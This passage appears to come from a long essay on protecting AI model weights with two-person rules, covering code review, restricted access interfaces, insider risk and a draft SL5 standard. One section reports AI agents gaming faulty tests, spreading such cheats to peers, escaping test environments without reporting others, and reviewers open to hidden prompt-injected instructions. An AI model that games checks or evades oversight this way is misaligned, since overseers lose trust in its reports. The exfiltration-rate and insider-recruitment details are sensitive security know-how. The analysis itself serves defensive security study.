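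Chipmakers would have to build and maintain these features, and a company would need to re-encrypt the model's key whenever it replaced an accelerator. Software can manage that even with 10,000 chips, but getting the hardware is harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines ways to make accelerators enforce rules themselves, from software changes to custom hardware, mainly for AI governance. It calls for a design that is highly secure, open to audit and ready by 2027. Similar changes could support binding, but they would not help with accelerators already in data centres unless software changes alone were enough.

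The binding also applies only to the encrypted copy. An approved chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the decrypted weights would work equally well on any other chip with enough memory. Someone who steals plaintext weights from an approved accelerator therefore has no further lock to defeat, unlike someone who steals a warhead with a lock inside it.

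## Google's two-person review of code and the automated use of weights

Software usually fetches the file, obtains the key and loads the decrypted weights into an accelerator's memory without human involvement, perhaps overnight after a power cut. A company that wants to keep the two-person rule therefore has to decide whether two people should approve every load or approve the software that does the loading. Google has taken the second approach in its data centres for years, mainly to protect its customers' data.

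### Programs that read the weights

Several kinds of automated job need the weights during a model's life:

| Job | What the program does | What usually starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpointing | Copies the weights from accelerator memory to storage during training | A timer |
| Evaluation | Loads a saved copy and tests the model | A new checkpoint |
| Conversion | Rewrites the files at lower precision, or in slices for different hardware | A model nearing release |
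| Deployment | Copies the files to data centres and loads them on servers | A new release or rising demand |
| Restart after failure | Reloads the weights on a repaired or replacement machine | A crash |

Delay is expensive for some of these jobs. If a training run crashes on 10,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, every hour spent waiting for two people to approve the restart wastes $20,000.

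Each program needs permission to open the weight files. It identifies itself with a machine credential, a secret or certificate that other systems recognise, much as an employee logs in with a password and perhaps a security key. The storage system might let the evaluation program read saved weights and the checkpointing program write them. If an engineer secretly changed the evaluation program to send a copy elsewhere, its entries in the read log would still look normal.

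Google (2019) distinguished between employees who open customers' data as part of their work, such as user support, and services that read it automatically. The NSA's response to Edward Snowden dealt with employees. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a report that system administrators could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency also barred anyone from entering its server rooms alone, and had about 15,000 sites to change. Those measures make it harder for an administrator to copy files by hand, but they don't address an administrator who alters a program that already has permission to read them.

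### The cost of approving every load

Suppose a company has 1,250 servers, each holding one copy of the model, and restarts each server once a day to install new software. Two people spend two minutes each approving every load:

1,250 loads × 2 people × 2 minutes = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 person-hours a day

Approving these loads would be full-time work for ten people, in five pairs that each approve 250 loads a day, nearly all of them legitimate. If one load in a million were malicious, a pair working 250 days a year would see one about every 16 years. They probably wouldn't recognise it, since the request would give the same server name and model as a legitimate one. The crews at Minot skipped a 45-minute inspection of cruise missiles, so reviewers probably wouldn't take more care over a prompt on a screen.

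Two approvals on a screen don't guarantee that two people gave them. Microsoft's *Why administrative passwords will never be like nuclear missile launchers* points out that one person could fill in both boxes on a login page that asks for two passwords. One person could also use two smartcards. Missile crews work in front of other people, whereas an administrator may be alone at home.

Google's operations are far too large for this kind of approval. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that the company launches more than 4 billion containers a week, each a package with a program and the files it needs. If each approval took four person-minutes, approving them all would take about 38 million person-hours a day, or nearly five million people working eight-hour shifts.

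Approving the software takes much less work. If two people each spent four hours examining the day's release, the total would be eight person-hours instead of 83, and it would stay at eight if the company added another 10,000 servers. The code is also worth examining, because it determines what the program does with the weights.

### How Google checks a program before it starts

The main account of Google's system is Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024. Borg is the software that assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization is the check that decides whether a program may run there under a given identity. A typical change goes through these steps:

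1. An engineer proposes a change to the source code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. The owners of the affected system must agree.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program. It signs a certificate that lists the source files, the build settings and a checksum of the result.
3. Someone, or another program, asks Borg to run the new program as a particular service.
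4. Borg's central controller compares the program with that service's policy. By default, both the code and its settings must come from the main repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed them.
5. If the program passes, the controller gives it a machine credential and starts it. Otherwise it does not run, even if the person asking had every right to start that service.

The build step exists because reviewers read source code, but servers run the finished program built from it. The attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds, an incident Lees and Chuvakin mention, inserted malicious code while the build system was assembling the product, so a review of the stored source would have found nothing. Google's signed certificate works rather like a seal on a nuclear component, because any later change to the program invalidates the signature.

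Google requires review for changes to settings as well as code, because changing the destination address could make a harmless program that copies weights to a new data centre harmful. A service's policy is also code, so an engineer who wants to loosen it needs a reviewer. Google protects the systems that enforce the policy with additional manual controls.

There are several exceptions. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies, and a few others have approved exemptions. Google often doesn't review every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason. Google then logs a snapshot of the code and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service.

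The exception that matters most for model weights is "iterative development of machine learning code," which Google says does not lend itself well to human review before deployment. Google says it uses alternative controls there but does not describe them. Researchers who train models may change their code many times a day, and that code often needs the weights. So the best-known working example of two-person review has a gap close to where an AI company would most want to use it.

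### Making the same change twice

A reviewer can approve a bad change by reading it carelessly. *Two-Person Control Administration* (Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, 2009) presents a more demanding method for system administrators. Its system, ISE-T (short for "I See Everything Twice"), gives each of two administrators a separate clone of the machine. Both carry out the same task on their clones, and ISE-T applies the change to the real machine only if the resulting files are equivalent. Even a reboot requires each administrator to create an empty file named "reboot".

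If the first administrator adds a secret account, the second clone won't have it, so the comparison fails even if the second administrator notices nothing suspicious. Pedersen, who includes ISE-T in his history of two-person control, describes a test in which the researchers asked users to install a back door of their own choosing. No two users made the same one, so ISE-T caught them all. This suggests that ISE-T can catch lone saboteurs, but the test didn't cover pairs working together, and Pedersen points out that colluding administrators could agree on a back door.

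Potter and colleagues admit that ISE-T is too expensive for many commercial sites. It also doesn't suit an engineer who has to experiment on a live machine to find a subtle fault. As a cheaper option, they offer a mode in which one administrator works alone and ISE-T saves every change for a later audit. They also suggest applying the full method to a central configuration server and using ordinary software to copy its settings to all the other machines.

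That last version could work well at an AI company. Two administrators could independently edit the list of programs allowed to receive a decryption key, or the limit on outgoing data, and 1,250 servers would apply the result. These settings are short, rarely change, and usually have one right answer. ISE-T would be much less useful for the programs themselves. Two engineers asked to write the same feature will write different code, and no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so for new code companies have to rely on one person reading another's work.

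### Signed code and no typing beside the weights

Thiergart and colleagues apply a stricter version of Google's approach in the draft SL5 standard. Only software on an approved list may run inside a Weight Enclave, and it must first pass testing suited to an attack by a state and then receive a cryptographic signature. The accelerators would also check signatures, down to the small programs that perform individual operations on the weights, so an intruder who had taken over the host computer could not load their own program onto the chip.

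The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclave. On an ordinary research machine, an engineer types a command, looks at the result and types another. Each command is in effect a small program that nobody has reviewed, and one line is enough to copy a file. If engineers could work this way inside the enclave, two-person review of everything else would do very little to protect the weights.

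Quick experiments can still run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. According to the draft, AI models are expected to write and run many of them without full human review. This addresses Google's machine-learning gap by moving unreviewed code away from the weights. It works for experiments that need only a model's outputs, but research on a protected model's internals has to happen in the enclave, where every new idea must wait for testing and a signature.

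People still perform some acts directly, such as changing who can use a key. Thiergart and colleagues want sensitive commands like this to require two people, at least one of them a custodian with the highest level of vetting. It would be sensible to require two people for signing a release as well. Anyone who can use the signing key without a second person can approve a program that no reviewer has seen, and companies sign releases rarely enough for two people to do it properly.

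### What the second person no longer sees

A nuclear team member must be able to recognise a wrong act and stop it, but a code reviewer reads a program before its inputs exist and isn't there to stop it when it runs.

Suppose the software that serves a model has a bug in the part that reads customers' prompts. The author and the reviewer are honest, but neither notices it. Months later, an attacker sends a prompt written to make the program run the attacker's commands. The program still has its valid signature and credential, and the weights are in its memory. Every check on the release worked as designed, but no second person is watching when the theft begins.

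The flaw is also on all 1,250 servers, so a thief could take a small piece of the weights from each, as in the example from Rinberg and colleagues. Each theft would be easy to miss on any single machine. A saboteur would benefit even more, because one bad release could damage the whole service at once.

Nuclear crews can repeat a mistake too, because an error in an approved procedure could affect every weapon of the type it covers. But the Air Force both approves procedures in advance and requires two people to watch each other carry them out, whereas two-person review of code provides only the advance approval.

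This matters less for programs than for people, who need watching partly because they may depart from the procedure. An unaltered program follows its code every time, including the bugs. Reviewers can also take as long as they like, test the program on a spare machine and re-examine it after an incident. Google keeps the source of its programs for at least 18 months, partly to allow this later examination.

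### Watching the program instead

Companies can automate some of the watching that a second person does in nuclear custody. A monitor could stop a serving program that starts writing to an unfamiliar address or sending far more data than customers requested. Like the second person, it would detect the act as it happened, and it could respond in less than a second. But it would detect only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers had anticipated, and it could still miss slow theft through normal-looking traffic.

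Google's own follow-up check runs at least once a day. It looks only for running programs that no longer meet their service's policy, including any that engineers started under the emergency procedure, and alerts the owners. It can't detect an approved program that an attacker has hijacked. A day between checks may also be too long, because a thief with a fast enough connection could copy the weights in minutes.

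The emergency procedure lets engineers restore a service first and examine the code afterwards, which makes sense when the main danger is a failed service. In its current form it suits weights poorly, because an insider could use it to run a copying program beside a model, and the alert might arrive after the copy had left. A company could instead limit emergency releases to versions it had already approved, or require two people to authorise new code on the spot. Emergencies should be rare enough to make this practical.

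Staged release is the other common precaution. The company might install new software on 12 servers, wait a day, then move to 125 and finally to all 1,250. Lees and Chuvakin describe policies that keep a program from advancing to the next stage unless it passes that stage's checks. Staging is good protection against accidents and clumsy sabotage, because a new version that crashes or corrupts answers affects only 12 servers. It is fairly weak protection against a patient thief, because each of those 12 servers already holds a complete copy of the weights, and malicious code could work perfectly until a certain date.

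### Whether an AI can be the second person

Song (2026) observes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that language models generate code faster than people can review it, and that companies have begun to use other models as reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that an accountable human must validate every change an AI makes.

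Google's ideas helped shape Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification. At the highest level of its *Source* requirements, two "trusted persons" must agree to each change, and a trusted person must be a human. However, an organisation can give a "trusted robot" a standing exemption from a rule for routine jobs, such as moving code between repositories, if no individual can change the robot's identity or code alone.

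An AI reviewer wouldn't get bored by the 250th request, and it would have no family for a gang to kidnap. But someone who controls its instructions can change its decision. *The End of Code Review* warns that an attacker may hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code itself. It also concedes that a human who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while a model may approve it silently.

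The evidence on how well AI reviewers detect errors is mixed. Song tested them on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. Newer models would probably find more. Still, a pair that misses over 40 per cent of planted errors is a weak barrier against someone deliberately hiding one.

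Two reviewers, like two guards, also add less protection when their failures are linked. If each misses one malicious change in ten, but the second misses half of what gets past the first, both miss one in twenty, compared with one in a hundred if their misses were independent. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors. *The End of Code Review* recommends using several different models and requiring them to agree, which should help, though perhaps less than the number of models suggests.

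Agents can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents were instructed not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

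Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A warning from an honest agent helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Results varied widely between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

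These results are a good reason not to count two agents from the same team as two independent approvers. If the second agent has read that similar code passed last week, that decision may influence its judgement. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared. An AI reviewer should therefore probably start each review in a new session, without the team's record of past approvals.

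The study is much weaker evidence about code review. Most of the agents were solving problems, and about 80 per cent of them were the same OpenAI model. In the one experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. The cheats were also fairly plain, and nobody had designed them to fool a reviewer. Vaid's experiments don't measure how often an AI would approve a carefully hidden back door.

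OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence so far that any agent in the OpenAI case tried to report or stop what the others were doing. The foundation suggests that the agents that found the shared message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not be typical. But the nuclear rules rely on the second person to report any violation they see.

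A model that reviews code for an enclave might be deciding which programs can copy its own weights, a conflict of interest that doesn't arise with ordinary software. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to later versions of their draft.

For now, an AI reviewer is safest with the power to veto releases but not to approve them. Two people would still have to approve each release, and the model could send it back. A compromised or unreliable model could delay a release but could not let through anything the humans had rejected. The main drawback would be false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models sometimes report errors in correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. If the veto is usually wrong, engineers will soon learn to override it.

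## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards and the engineers who need access

Reviewing programs before they run covers the software that loads model weights, but not an engineer who has to open the weights to find out why a training run failed. A nuclear unit can plan a job like that months ahead, but an AI company may need it done the same afternoon. The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 include a two-person rule for this kind of access.

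### Asking for access

An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, a device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. The employee also gives a reason, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. According to Anthropic, the permission expires automatically after a limited period.

This is dual authorization, in which the approver doesn't have to be in the same building or watch what the engineer does next. The Air Force would count an engineer alone with a nuclear weapon as a violation. An approver can judge whether the engineer's reason is plausible, but a thief could give the same plausible reason, such as "debugging the serving software."

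Anthropic claims only that the control makes the compromise of any one user account less likely to expose the weights. Nuclear crews hardly have this problem, because nobody can enter a maintenance bay as someone else by stealing a password. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account can act as that engineer, who may not know. Requiring a second person's approval is a good defence, especially if the approver calls the engineer to ask about the request.

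The time limit also helps. If engineers have permanent access, an intruder who takes over any of their accounts can reach the weights at any hour. If each engineer instead opens access for two hours once a week, each account has it only about 1.2 per cent of the time. An intruder can wait for the next window, but has to stay hidden until then.

The rule had gaps when Anthropic introduced it. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps but did not describe those exceptions or bypasses.

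### Who the standard covers

ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights from politically motivated hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It is not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten other groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks using unknown software flaws.

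Anthropic leaves them out because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This argument is reasonable for chemical and biological weapons, the main danger ASL-3 addresses, because a capable state already has experts in both. The argument is much weaker for a model that can find software flaws or speed up AI research, because a state might well want to steal such a model.

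A footnote defines a "basic" insider as someone with no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, is a "sophisticated" insider, and ASL-3 doesn't cover them. The label depends on access rather than skill, so it applies to a new engineer who can request two hours of access but not to a skilled hacker in the accounts department.

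Two-party authorization therefore applies to people whom ASL-3 doesn't require Anthropic to stop. It may well hinder them, but Anthropic could meet the standard even if it didn't. Nuclear rules, by contrast, reserve the strictest screening and supervision for people who can reach a weapon.

This exclusion was new. The standard comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the change to the text was small, but the standard no longer promised to protect the weights from anyone with access to them.

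Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, adding a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new version left "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the company's safeguards. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of its board, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports, and this may make the company's claims easier to check.

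### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, so the weights can be no safer than those companies' machines. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no exception for teams that work for the cloud providers, including Google, which also builds rival models. He thought senior people at a provider could probably get at the weights without much trouble, in which case Anthropic wasn't keeping its promise.

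An Anthropic employee disagreed in the discussion that followed, but stressed that they didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners and that the judgement belonged to others. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against the groups it had listed, which they read as including a cloud provider's staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The employee also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

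Much of the disagreement was about the footnote. Read literally, it counts an executive at a cloud provider as a sophisticated insider if they can ask for access to a machine that holds Claude's weights. Anthropic would then have made no promise about that executive and couldn't have broken one, but the promise would also exclude people whom most readers would call outsiders. Habryka thought there might be hundreds of them with both motive and opportunity, or perhaps only tens. The employee had assumed that "sophisticated insider" meant someone with authorised access to the weights, and even after asking around couldn't explain why the policy was worded differently.

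Habryka was right about the wording, because a security standard shouldn't leave the company's own staff unsure what it means. His accusation is harder to assess because it depends on what an executive at Google or Amazon could do unnoticed, and he called his view of that a best guess. Anthropic requires its partners to have audit logs, protections against insiders and code review by more than one person. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the post, but Habryka wasn't sure what to make of it. Outsiders can't test how well the partners' controls work, so the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic was in breach.

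The United States once had a similar problem with nuclear bombs on allied airfields, and put locks inside the weapons. The nearest equivalent for a rented data centre is confidential computing.

### Which jobs need the weights

A company has to rely less on people's honesty when fewer of them can open the weights. RAND found that people use weights frequently but that most uses "do not require flexible read access to the full weights", so an engineer may need to use the model without needing the file itself.

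| Work | What the engineer needs | A possible restricted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Its answers | Text in and text out |
| Training | Progress measurements, and the power to stop or change the run | Reviewed software that updates the weights itself |
| Fine-tuning | A way to supply examples and corrections | A service that keeps the weights on its own servers |
| Performance engineering | Timings and memory use | Mostly random numbers in place of the real weights |
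| Interpretability | The model's internal calculations, and sometimes the weights | The researcher's own code, with a cap on its output |
| Debugging | Occasionally the actual numbers | An isolated room |

Performance engineers, who make models run faster, can often use random weights instead of the real ones, because a chip takes about the same time to multiply any two numbers. An exception is models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because the real weights determine which parts are busiest. Engineers who store the weights at lower precision also have to check that the real model still gives good answers, although a testing service can do that.

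For SL3, RAND proposes three kinds of restricted interface. The simplest is a set of functions that the security team has checked. A fine-tuning service might offer two such functions. One runs the model forwards, taking text in numerical form and returning the last layer's output. The other runs it backwards, taking a measure of how that output should change and returning the corresponding change to the input. Researchers can build a good deal of training on these functions without reading the weights.

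The functions need careful checking, because an interface can leak weights without offering a way to download them. RAND gives the example of code that returns one chosen weight at a time. A program that called this code a million times a second could copy a trillion-parameter model in under 12 days. Letting engineers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, is also risky, because they could write one whose score reveals the weights.

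RAND's second interface lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data they can take out. In its example, the limit is one gigabyte per researcher per month. RAND advises assuming that a thief would keep only four bits of each weight, which would shrink a one-terabyte model stored at two bytes per weight to 250 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need almost 21 years to copy out the shrunken model, and two working together would need over ten.

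In RAND's example, 50 such accounts could together take out 600 gigabytes a year. But in the same passage, RAND suggests limiting the total to less than 1 per cent of the model's size a year, which here is 10 gigabytes. To stay within that limit, the company would have to cut each account's quota to about 17 megabytes a month.

Even a full gigabyte would be a tight limit for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. Researchers often record the numbers inside a model as it processes text. If each of 100 layers produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording one token takes two megabytes, and the monthly quota covers 500 tokens. Researchers would have to do nearly all their analysis inside and take out only charts and summaries.

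The third option is a room with no outside connections, where engineers can work on the weights freely but can't bring in or remove any electronic device. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to scale. It resembles the secure reading room that Volkov and colleagues proposed for auditors.

Existing tools are one of the main obstacles. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives users the full weights, so it meets none of the three conditions. Companies would have to replace or adapt it. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Ease of use matters because engineers will ask for exceptions within weeks if a tool is slow or awkward.

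### The dispute over the "low tens"

RAND's experts were especially divided over whether a company has to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the "low tens".

A simple model shows why the number matters under a two-person rule. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning that they would help a thief, and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. The figure is only for illustration. With *n* people, the chance that at least two are compromised is:

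1 − 0.995ⁿ − n × 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that at least two of 20 people are compromised is 1 − 0.9046 − 0.0909, or about 0.45 per cent. Here 0.9046 is the chance that nobody is compromised, and 0.0909 is the chance that exactly one person is.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.0% |
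| 500 | 92% | 71% |

A group of 500 has 25 times as many people as a group of 20 but is about 160 times as likely to contain a compromised pair, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Requiring a third approver would reduce the risk from 71 to 46 per cent in the large group and from 0.45 to about 0.01 per cent in the small one, so adding approvers is a poor substitute for limiting how many people have access.

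But two compromised people also have to find each other. If they work for different governments, they may not know about each other, and approaching a colleague is dangerous. If the same government recruited both, it can introduce them.

Two compromised employees also have to be paired as requester and approver. Suppose exactly two of the 500 employees are compromised and the system picks each approver at random. Each time one of them makes a request, there is a 1 in 499 chance that the other is picked to approve it. If one of them makes a request every working day for a year, the chance of at least one match rises to about 39 per cent. If employees can choose their own approvers, the pair need only one request. Random assignment is an easy improvement, although an approver from a distant team may not understand the work well enough to question it.

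The model also assumes that an honest approver always stops a dishonest colleague. An approver who accepts any plausible reason won't, and the middle column of the table is then the relevant measure of risk. Even with 20 people, it gives a 9.5 per cent chance that someone on the list would help a thief.

The chances are also unlikely to be independent, or to stay at 0.5 per cent when the list shrinks. A spy agency with 20 targets can spend far more on each than one with 500. If that raised each person's chance to 5 per cent, the risk that at least two of the 20 were compromised would be about 26 per cent. RAND describes how recruiters can hide whom they work for and tailor a story to the target. They might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down. They can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee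 unless he or she does more.

This casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the case for keeping the access list short. When more people have access, an attacker has more people to try to recruit and more accounts to break into, and unusual requests are harder to notice.

Restricted interfaces could settle much of the argument over how many people should have access, because "access" can mean very different things. RAND's SL3 limits would let 20 people copy the weights and 50 work on them directly in an isolated room. Another 100, twice the number in RAND's quota example, could run their own code under an output cap. Thousands more could use the model through text alone. The experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people are right about who should be able to copy the weights. Those who called such a cut infeasible have a better case about everyday research, where a strict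 interface protects the weights more than a short access list does.

At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving changes to the code that controls access, so that others have time to see and block them. This would stop an intruder who had taken over two engineers' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. The independence of the two engineers doesn't matter much if a third is likely to read the change before it is approved.

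### What an employer may ask

Screening is meant to reduce the 0.5 per cent itself. RAND recommends background checks for all employees at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems. This sounds like the military's Personnel Reliability Program, but a private company has fewer powers than the military.

The military programme can use medical records, a government security investigation and reports from commanders. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may ask current employees about their health only if the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A routine psychiatric review of every engineer would be hard to justify under that standard. California, where OpenAI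 and Anthropic are based, also protects most workers who use cannabis in their own time, with an exception for jobs that need a federal clearance.

A company can still check references and, within limits, criminal records. It can ask about conflicts of interest and monitor activity on its own systems. Monitoring work accounts is probably more useful than investigating private lives, because it can also catch an intruder using an honest employee's account.

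Nationality is the hardest part of the comparison. Nuclear duties require a security clearance, which the government normally grants only to US citizens. Private employers generally can't copy that rule. Federal law forbids discrimination by national origin. In most cases, it also forbids companies from preferring citizens over refugees or recent permanent residents unless a law or government contract requires it.

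Such a rule would also exclude a large share of the people who build the models. AI Frontiers cited an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Some of them have become US citizens and many don't work at US companies, so the estimate isn't a count of foreign nationals at those companies. Still, it suggests that a company restricting access to citizens could lose many of its best engineers, and some might take their knowledge to a competitor.

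Screening by citizenship and clearance is also imperfect. RAND's examples of insiders include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from within US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI. Edward Snowden was a US citizen with a top-secret clearance when he took the NSA's files in 2013. The agency afterwards introduced two-person sign-off, so it no longer relied on screening alone.

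An AI company can copy that response without any special legal powers, and Anthropic's two-party control is much the same idea. Snowden's case also shows one way around such a control. According to an NSA memo to Congress, a civilian colleague entered his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If a system requires only two passwords, someone who has captured a colleague's password can approve their own request. A physical key makes this harder, as long as colleagues don't lend their keys or leave them plugged in.

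### Recent insider cases

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Authorities arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. Prosecutors allege that he hid the device, wrapped in toilet paper, about two days before staff found it, and that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates although he was not authorised to enter it. They also say he had used a productivity tool to look up the company's meeting rooms and calendars.

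Ifeng's *OpenAI Conference Room Bugging Case* (2026) reported that the engineer, who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison.

A judge agreed in late November to release him on a $1 million bond until his trial, due to begin in January. According to Ifeng's report on the bail ruling (2026), his lawyers' motion said prosecutors had conceded that they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent, and prosecutors replied that the motion had no basis for assuming their investigation was over.

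Even if the allegations are true, they concern conversations, which two-party authorization for weights does not protect. The relevant defence is searching for hidden devices. RAND recommends a thorough search about once a month at SL3, and Anthropic listed regular sweeps among its plans in 2024. A device planted at a random time would stay in place for about 15 days on average before a monthly sweep, compared with the roughly two days alleged here.

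Other cases have involved information that employees could read or carry. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of obtaining Apple's secrets through insiders. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm (Fortune, 2024). The indictment accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. It also alleged that a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge at a Google office in the United States while he was in China, to make him appear to be at work.

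A badge or key check can confirm that two credentials were present, but a colleague doing a favour can defeat it without meaning harm. Colleagues can also notice things that no system records. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases that led to an employee's conviction for taking data. Training staff to report such behaviour requires no lie detector or citizenship rule, though in the other cases there may have been nothing to report.

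## The 2026 draft standard for the highest security level

Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 safeguards would stop employees with access to the weights, or states that specifically target the company. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to stop both. It is probably the most detailed public plan for strict custody of model weights, and some of its rules resemble those that nuclear weapons crews follow.

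### The task force and the attacker it plans for

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit. Two months later, Thiergart said it had about 40 members. By March 2026, when it published the draft, its technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. A second group, made up of senior security leaders, advised them.

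The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but notes that being listed doesn't necessarily mean endorsing everything in the document. The list suggests that people at two leading companies helped shape the requirements, but not that either company has agreed to follow them.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but isn't asking them to adopt it now. The first version therefore covers mainly what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is a set of additions to a US government catalogue of security controls. Later versions will fill in much of the rest, so a company could follow this whole draft and still fall short of SL5.

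The task force updated the draft on 4 June 2026 but kept it at version 0.1, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The June text of its *Security Architecture Overview* describes the same design as the March draft. Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the research training programme MATS.

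The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can work for several years and spend up to $1 billion, roughly what Stuxnet reportedly cost. They can also use a state's infrastructure and the footholds that state has built up over decades. Besides the weights, the draft aims to protect research, software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out.

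### Red Zones and Weight Enclaves

Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on an SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network can cover several sites. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals take place in the network's Weight Enclaves. Each enclave must fit inside one facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave.

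Every computer on the SL5 Network, including those on researchers' desks, must be in a Red Zone. The design comes from the rooms in which the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them.
- People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.
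- Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and may not hold video calls.
- Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is in approved locked containers.

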